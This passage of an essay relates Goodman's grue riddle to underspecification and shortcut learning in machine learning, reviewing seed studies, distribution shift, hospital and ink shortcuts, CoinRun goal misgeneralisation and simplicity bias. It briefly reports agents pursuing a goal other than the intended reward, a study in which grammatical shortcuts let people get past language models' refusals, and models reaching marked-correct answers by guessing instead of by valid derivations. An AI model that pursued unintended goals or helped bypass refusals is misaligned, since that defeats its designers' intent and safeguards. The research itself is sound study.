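D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained the copies on images from four types of camera and tested them on a fifth. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two copies gave disease probabilities that were almost equally well calibrated on all four training cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth. A companion test on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies within some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation, and the researchers present the one exception as exploratory.

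A genetic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can be predicted almost perfectly from another, so analysts sort them into clusters and keep one from each. The choice of which to keep is open, and D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing different variants. All 1,000 predicted about equally well for British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, but their accuracy varied far more among participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation.

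Two variants in a cluster are like green and grue before *t*, since they nearly always occur together in the British sample. Perhaps only one of them affects the eye, and the other may be a good substitute only while they remain correlated. The standard software's rule for choosing one variant to represent each cluster did slightly better than chance in the British data and no better than chance in the other group.

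A model trained on hospital records can also rely on either signs of illness or signs of hospital routine. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The versions differed in their seed and in one component of the network, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the standard test. The researchers then altered the test records by moving every entry to another time of day and deleting blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions. The alterations reversed many decisions in two versions that differed only in their seed, but the reversals in each were mostly for different patients or at different times.

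A preliminary check suggests that this reliance on routine was avoidable. A version trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test data. That points to underspecification, because if the failure were structural, removing the time stamps would have lowered the score.

### A hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, provide perhaps the clearest case. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained network and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. On held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

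McCoy and colleagues then used a test set designed to detect whether a model relies on the crude rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The rule gives the right answer often enough in the training data that a model can learn it. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would have given 50%.

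The models that relied on the crude rule and those that made more use of grammar also differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups occupied separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low error, separated by settings with higher error. Once a model is in one basin, nothing in training pushes it toward the other, because the error is about as low in both.

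D'Amour and colleagues extended the result by repeating BERT's original training five times and fine-tuning each of the five networks 20 times. Performance on McCoy's test depended on the random seeds used in both stages, so some of the differences existed before fine-tuning began.

They used a similar set of 100 models, which rated how similar two sentences are in meaning, to study gender stereotypes. For each profession, such as doctor, they compared a model's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model free of gender associations would give equal ratings. The researchers then correlated the gap for each profession with the share of women who work in it. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although all of them matched human ratings about equally well on the ordinary test (correlations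 of 0.87 to 0.90). Models could be accurate without strong stereotypes, and the seed had a large influence on which models had them.

### Seed studies since 2025

The effect also appears in systems newer and larger than BERT. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds. The word error rate, roughly the percentage of words a model gets wrong, differed by 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst runs on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. With a model four times the size and three seeds, the range was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

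All the runs began with identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training. Without dropout, 78% of the variation in the study's main fairness measure remained, so most of the variation may come from the order of the same recordings in training.

Ginjala and colleagues also studied what reduces the variation, mainly in the error-rate gaps between demographic groups. They compared the effect of the seed with the effect of how strongly the model is designed to compress audio. With 460 hours of clean recordings, the seed had the larger effect on 23 of 30 measures. When they added 500 hours of more varied speech, it had the larger effect on only 6. But going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the variation between seeds by 37%. This fits Goodman's riddle, since the extra recordings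 were of the same kind. A direct test of variety against quantity was inconclusive with six seeds, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

Models can also differ on inputs very close to their training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. For 100 test images, they used software that tries to prove that no change to the pixels within a small fixed limit would alter the network's answer. At one limit, the software succeeded on 54% of images for the average network, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. In a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, the share of images with a proof varied by up to 11.8 points.

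The figure of 28.9 was the largest Le and Cao found across the several limits they tried, though the neighbouring limits gave 22.3 and 20.5. Some of the variation may also come from how easy the networks are to analyse, because the software had only five minutes per image and a failed proof does not show that a harmful change exists.

Results for large language models are more mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. Average accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and accuracy on logic problems was 35.6% in the second run and about 55% in the others. The researchers had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. Because the runs were not equally accurate, this is not strictly underspecification. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length,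 so the training did produce some behaviours consistently.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether language models trained with three different seeds give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical partner. The models mostly agreed, with a median gap of 0.02 between the best and worst seed on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Larger gaps tended to occur in constructions that the models had learned less well.

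Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern by comparing the probabilities that models assign to the next word. Models with different seeds become more alike early in training and then diverge. Larger models later slowly converge again, but smaller ones never do. The models agree more on common words than on rare ones. Seeds seem to matter least where training data are plentiful, which is also where a rival function could differ least.

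Comparisons between methods can therefore be unreliable even with huge test sets. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added seed variation to a formula for judging claims that one medical-imaging method beats another. A larger test set reduces the uncertainty about a particular model's score, but not the variation between seeds. If that variation is one point for each method, the difference between them has a standard error of at least √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. If one method then leads by one point, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the other is really better.

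### Accuracy on the line

There is also strong evidence that in-distribution accuracy is a good guide to accuracy elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which Belrose and Pope cited against counting arguments, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. For each pair of datasets, it plotted every model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on the shifted one. The points often lay close to a straight line.

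The axes used the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. *R*², the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, measures how well a line fits. It was 0.997 for a remake of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, 0.996 for a remake of ImageNet, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Models scored lower on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line and hardly ever off it.

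This can be true even though models of equal accuracy diverge, partly because the two kinds of study look at different ranges of accuracy. Miller and colleagues compared bad models with good ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same score, which all sit at about one point on the horizontal axis. An *R*² of 0.99 still leaves deviations from the line about a tenth as large as the overall spread. If accuracies on the shifted data have a standard deviation of 15 points, the deviations have a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points, which is comparable to the differences between seeds on many of the corrupted images.

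A deeper reason concerns the direction of the shift, and Miller and colleagues make it precise with a simple model. The model has two equally common classes, whose examples are scattered around the points **μ** and −**μ** in *d*-dimensional space, with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. If **θ** is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(**θ**·**μ**/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is the probit scale.

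Now let the shift replace **μ** with α**μ** + β**Δ**, where **Δ** is some direction of length 1, and replace σ with γσ. (These α and β are just the sizes of the changes.) Substituting them gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) **θ**·**Δ**.

The first term on the right is a straight line, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the classifier, so it can differ between two classifiers that were equally accurate. If **Δ** is a random direction in *d* dimensions, **θ**·**Δ** is typically about 1/√*d*, which is tiny when *d* is large.

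With α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and *d* = 100,000, nearly every classifier that starts at 95% accuracy falls to 87.5%. But if **Δ** points directly against one classifier's **θ**, that classifier falls to about 74%, while another 95% classifier whose **θ** is perpendicular to the first falls only to 87.5%. D'Amour and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple kind of neural network. For any such network, some small shift roughly triples its error but barely affects another network with the same in-distribution error.

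How reassuring equal accuracy is therefore depends on whether the change in the data involves the features on which the models differ. Remaking a dataset by the same procedure changes many small things at once, none of them connected to any one network. But pixelating every image, or swapping subject and object in every sentence, may change exactly the feature whose use training left undetermined.

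### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues found an exception themselves in the Camelyon17 dataset, where the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The dataset contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used for training, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

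Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at the same data. They took ten networks that differed in their seed and retrained the final layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For a given network, the versions that were more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. This pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes. The points then formed a vertical line, with equal accuracy at the training hospitals and varying accuracy at the new one.

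A vertical line indicates underspecification and a falling line indicates a structural conflict, so Camelyon17 seems to have both problems. Teney and colleagues found falling patterns to some extent in four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these patterns by sampling too narrow a range of models, since different network designs often behave alike. If they are right, developers who always keep the model with the best in-distribution accuracy will sometimes discard the one that would have performed best in use.

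Another criticism concerns the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line appears because popular benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to measure. If a misleading feature still predicts the label in the "shifted" data, relying on it doesn't lower a model's accuracy there.

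Averaging over a benchmark may also hide harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched benchmarks for large groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. In one test, 1,800 models classified chest X-rays from a new hospital system as normal or abnormal. The correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a selected 55,000 of them.

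Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on three-quarters of the data. If a model gains 10 points on 23% of the images and loses 1 point on the other 77%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. The models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged area around the heart.

Because a search through so many images could find such a group by chance, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. Randomly chosen groups kept the positive correlation, and groups of the hardest images showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The size of the effect varies a lot between benchmarks. In one made of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation was 6% of the images.

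Misleading features also make it harder to predict accuracy under a shift without new labels. One prediction method uses the rate at which pairs of models agree, which often follows the same line as accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows that when a misleading feature is present, agreement is higher than accuracy would suggest, presumably because models that rely on the same feature make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared prediction methods and found that they fail on groups of examples defined by such features but work reasonably well on ordinary categories.

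### Rivals that nobody had to invent

Among the hundred BERTs, standard training on a standard dataset produced both models whose outputs depended on who visited whom and models whose outputs did not. No one had defined either function beforehand. This answers, for at least some rivals, the criticism that no sensible learner would choose them. Critics could always say that of "grue", a word Goodman had to make up, and of the reversed function *f*′, which exists only because someone can define it.

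Goodman could take for granted that everybody projects green, and he drew on that shared practice to explain what distinguishes the predicates people actually project. In the experiments, runs of the same training procedure disagree on some inputs, so there is no shared practice to draw on for those inputs. One cannot defend a particular model's answer there by saying that this kind of network gives that answer when trained on this kind of data, because another run of the same network on the same data gave a different one.

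Trained models still differ far less than Wolpert's theorem allows. Two functions chosen at random from all those that fit the training data would agree on only half of new yes/no cases. The BERTs agreed on about 93% of held-out examples with three possible answers. Even on ObjectNet, two ResNet-50 runs chose the same label, out of a thousand, about half the time. Training has a strong inductive bias, but it doesn't fully determine how a model handles new cases.

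Retraining does not reveal all of those open questions. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set, and that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the training algorithm or the data representation, would probably uncover more. Agreement between runs also does not show that they have learned the right function. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models got the same 526 of 9,815 held-out examples wrong. Some of those examples had faulty labels, but others were pairs of sentences that shared many words and differed in meaning, and on these every model followed the same crude rule.

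## Shortcut features as real cases of grue

All hundred BERT models made some of their mistakes by relying on a shortcut feature, the number of words that two sentences share. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it under some distribution shift that matters. Many researchers call such features "spurious". *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as near synonyms, although "spurious" more often refers to an accidental correlation in a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to a feature that models pick up easily.

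*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on held-out data from the training distribution but fail when the data change. Overfitted rules already do badly on the held-out data, while the intended rule still works when the data change. The paper's simplest example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. "Top right or bottom left" is the exclusive-or of "top" and "left", so this rule has the same logical form as grue.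 It was easy to learn because the network had a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned it.

Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the colour of the walls, although rats have poor colour vision.

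### Hospitals, ink and grass

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested them on X-rays from Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

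The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so the higher combined score probably came from telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so a rule that goes only by the hospital scores 0.861.

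A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

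To test whether networks use this information, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the sets differed in how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
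| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better an image's hospital predicted its diagnosis, the better the networks did on new images from the same hospitals, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that performance in Indiana fell, because the Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia and each score there could be off by about 0.09.

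Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a network would work in many hospitals but fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated.

D'Amour and colleagues' surgical ink example of a structural failure comes from a more direct experiment. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without violet surgical ink. The classifier correctly classified 90 of the 107 moles as harmless without ink, but only 49 with it. When the ink was cropped out, it classified 104 correctly. Because the same moles appear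 in all three sets, differences between patients cannot explain the result. The researchers suggest that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training, but their experiment did not test this.

Image backgrounds are the most familiar shortcut feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and that label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

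This case matches grue exactly if cows and grass always appear together in training. Let *x* be 1 if a photograph shows a cow and 0 if not. Let *s* be 0 if it shows both a cow and grass or neither, as every training photograph does, and 1 if it shows only one, as with a cow on a beach or an empty meadow. Then "on grass" is *x* ⊕ *s*, the formula for grue with "cow" in place of "green".

### The coin and the end of the level

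Two descriptions of a goal can coincide in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level for each attempt. The agent starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

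The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent stays competent on new inputs but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and to make the description precise, they compared how probable a sequence of moves would be for a program pursuing some goal and for an arbitrary program. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had only memorised a route.

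An agent that went to the coin would have earned just as much reward in training, so this is underspecification. But every random seed produced the same rival behaviour, so comparing seeds, which exposed the differences between the BERT models, would have revealed nothing here.

The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, which learned different things. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that maximised this estimate would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. "Go to the coin", "go to the wall" and "go as far right as possible" had all described the same behaviour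 in training, yet a single training run produced an actor that went as far right as possible and a critic whose estimates were highest at the wall.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by training further on the new levels without reward information, an opportunity Goodman's gemmologist does not have. Maze agents were harder to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

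In another maze, the reward in training was always a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Seeking yellow things and seeking lines both fit the training data, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

### A change of units

A small calculation shows why training can favour a shortcut that fits no better than the intended feature. Suppose a model has to output 1 for one class of objects and −1 for the other, using two lengths, the intended feature and the shortcut. Both lengths are one yard above average in the first class and one yard below in the second. The intended feature is in yards, so its values are 1 and −1, while the shortcut is in feet, so its values are 3 and −3.

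A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. It fits the data perfectly if

*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1,

where *w*₁ is the weight on the intended feature and *w*₂ the weight on the shortcut. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Using only the intended feature requires weights of 1 and 0, and using only the shortcut requires 0 and 1/3. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.1 and 0.3.

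Gradient descent finds this solution if both weights start at zero. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so *w*₂ is always three times *w*₁. At the end of training, the intended feature contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the output and the shortcut contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

Now suppose the model is given an object from the first class whose shortcut feature is reversed. The output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is wrong. If the intended feature had been in feet and the shortcut in yards, the output would have been 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is right. The objects and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the prediction depends on how someone chose to describe the data, as it does with "green" and "grue".

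In general, when two features have sizes *a* and *b*, the first contributes *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²) of the output, so a threefold difference in size becomes a ninefold difference in influence. Developers often rescale their inputs to a common spread, which here would give each feature half the output and produce a tie when they conflict. But rescaling individual inputs does not help if the shortcut takes up more of them, as grass usually takes up more of a photograph than the cow does. If the intended feature is one pixel and the shortcut is nine identical pixels of the same size, the smallest-weight fit again gives the intended feature 0.1 of the output and the shortcut 0.9.

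### Which features networks use when several suffice

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They made artificial data from two hidden numbers, each tending to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut no more often than that, but they made the shortcut larger, in some cases by a factor of 64 or more. They then compared how much each trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier for the same data did.

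Networks relied too heavily on the shortcut when the two features were equally predictive. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it more than on the intended feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks favored the shortcut more strongly.

Linear models showed little of this bias because their features were noisy and sometimes disagreed, so the data determined how much each should contribute. Tripling a feature's size then only cuts its best weight to a third. In the calculation with yards and feet, the features never disagreed, so the data fixed only the total of their contributions, and the preference for small weights determined how that total was divided.

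For networks with one wide hidden layer of a common nonlinear kind, Hermann and colleagues derived the approximate rule that the feature with the larger product *a*μ has more influence. Here *a* is the feature's size, and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in units of the feature's spread. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. By this rule, the less reliable feature has more influence once it is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other.

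A standard image network did the same with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, relying too much on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. Making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on mismatched pictures by far more than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

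A feature is also easier to use when a simpler boundary separates the classes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ranked features by the number of straight pieces this boundary needs. Their simplest feature needed one piece, with one class on each side. A more complex feature, in which the classes alternated in five bands, needed four. They proved that a network with one hidden layer will rely almost entirely on a one-piece feature over a three-band one, even if the gap between the classes is much smaller on the one-piece feature.

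In their experiments, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the complex features had no effect on the networks' predictions, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. The researchers got the same result with pictures of a handwritten digit above a vehicle, where a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. The networks used only the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

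In their most surprising experiment, the simple feature was only 95% predictive, while the complex ones were perfectly predictive. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% test accuracy, but networks trained on all the features used the simple one and got about 95%. The networks' inductive bias was so strong that they used the worse predictor even on the training distribution.

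It is unclear how often real features compete in this extreme way. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They offer a rigorous treatment for networks with one hidden layer. Availability may also be hard to separate from predictivity in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose as the researchers made the shortcut more predictive.

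### Shortcuts in recent models

Much larger training sets contain shortcuts too. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and file compression leave in photographs. In a set of about 40 million captioned images, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so focal length carries some information about the subject.

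To test the effect of such correlations, they recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 settings, assigned one setting to each class, and varied the share of images that followed the assignment, much as Zech and colleagues had varied the pneumonia rates. As this share rose, networks became more accurate on test images with the same pairing of class and setting, but their accuracy on the original test images fell once the correlation was strong. The networks also became better at detecting traces that the researchers had not manipulated, such as those of the make of camera.

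In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found 124 misleading associations in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models have these associations even though they have no single training task whose labels a feature could predict. For example, a model may answer that it is raining in a sunlit picture because someone is holding an umbrella. None of the 15 models scored above 37.9% on the original multiple-choice questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%.

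The scores are low partly because the researchers started from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong. OpenAI's o3 provides a fairer test because they did not use it to choose the questions. On newly generated images with the same misleading features, it scored 50%, against 85% on ordinary questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the much stronger models in use at the end of 2026.

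Fine-tuning a smaller model on images with misleading features raised its score from 35.2% to 78.4%, even though the test used associations absent from the fine-tuning. However, its overall performance fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the models owe some of their ordinary success to shortcuts. That seems plausible, since an umbrella really is evidence of rain, though it shouldn't outweigh visible sunshine. This kind of fine-tuning also depends on examples that separate the two features, and *MVI-Bench* (2025) warns that shortcuts remain difficult to remove when training supplies correct answers without reasons.

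Grammar can be a shortcut feature in text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, and that people can exploit this to get past a model's refusals. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm those models' training data. They did not test reasoning models.

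Some authors use "shortcut" to mean a method of solving a problem rather than a feature of the input. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined correct answers to science problems for guessing, numerical search and other substitutes for a valid derivation. Depending on the model, these accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct. The share was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Marking only the final answer cannot distinguish a derivation from a lucky guess, just as the original CoinRun levels could not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. But a numerical search may well work on new problems too, so it need not fail the way a shortcut feature does.

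### Where shortcuts and grue differ

A ban on predicates that look contrived to us would exclude grue, but not "on grass", "at the right-hand end" or "next to violet ink". The grass rule looks as artificial as grue when written as *x* ⊕ *s*, but it doesn't have to be written that way. Carnap's ban on predicates that mention a particular place might exclude "taken at Mount Sinai", but the network receives only pixels, and the pixel patterns that identify the hospital can be described without mentioning any place.

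Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, make a similar point about Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. They accept that it would favour green over grue, but they also discuss a classifier that seemed to identify criminals from portraits and, according to a rebuttal, was detecting whether people frowned. "People who frown are criminals" is a simple hypothesis, and Occam's razor does not exclude it. In the star-and-moon and digit-and-vehicle experiments, ease of learning led the networks to the shortcut.

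Some shortcut failures are also unlike projecting grue because they are failures to guess what the designers wanted, rather than false predictions. The color of an emerald dug up after *t* doesn't depend on what anyone intended, and neither does whether a patient has pneumonia. But whether the maze agent should have gone for the red line depends on what its designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

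The most important difference is that many shortcuts already fail on some of the training data, whereas no number of emeralds examined before *t* can favour green over grue. If 1% of 100,000 cow photographs show cows that are not on grass, the collection contains 1,000 counterexamples to the grass rule. A held-out set from the same source would also contain some, so ordinary testing could detect a model that relied on grass alone. The stars and moons, the original CoinRun levels and the yellow line contain no such counterexamples, so they are the cases closest to Goodman's.

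Counterexamples in the data do not guarantee that training will use them. The CoinRun agents learned from the 2% of levels with a misplaced coin, but networks tested by Shah and colleagues kept using a feature that was wrong 5% of the time even though perfect ones were available. More data can also strengthen a shortcut. The 1,353 NIH images with pneumonia refute the rule that only Mount Sinai patients have it, but not the claim that an image from Mount Sinai is far more likely to show it. That claim is true of these hospitals, and every further batch of images from them would confirm it. A network that minimises its errors on such data should therefore use the hospital to predict pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that making a dataset larger rarely removes its shortcuts.

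The definition of a shortcut also doesn't help to identify one in advance, because it refers to a shift that may not have happened yet. Before anyone moved the coin, "go right" was a successful rule with no obvious flaw. Advice to avoid shortcut features therefore helps about as little as advice to project only projectible predicates.

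## Simplicity, and simplicity in which language

An obvious proposal is that the projectible hypothesis is the simplest one that fits the observations. On this view, we should expect green emeralds rather than grue ones because "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "emeralds are green if someone examines them before 2030 and blue otherwise", which adds another colour and a date.

Goodman objects that a hypothesis is simple or complicated only relative to a particular vocabulary. By the symmetry argument, speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to state the green hypothesis, so they would find the grue hypothesis simpler.

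Computer scientists have a more exact measure of simplicity than word counts, and a theorem limits how much that measure depends on the choice of language. If the limit were tight enough, it would answer Goodman.

### Description length

An object's description length in a language is the number of bits in its shortest description in that language. Kolmogorov complexity is description length in a general-purpose programming language. Let *U* be a universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other. The complexity *K*ᵤ(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* output *x*.

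*Law without law* (Müller, 2019), a proposal in the foundations of physics, gives three examples. A million zeros have a short program, and so do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random. The results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. No algorithm can compute *K*ᵤ for every string, so anyone who uses it in practice has to approximate it.

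In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a method of prediction. Suppose *U* runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. Any particular program of *k* bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so if one output's shortest program is 10 bits shorter than another's, the first output tends to be about a thousand times as probable before any observations. The learner then drops every program that the observations contradict and predicts with the rest.

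The choice of *U* matters less than one might fear. Take a second universal machine, *V*, and write an interpreter, which is a program that makes *U* behave like *V*. If the interpreter has *c* bits, putting it in front of any program for *V* gives a program for *U* with the same output. Therefore

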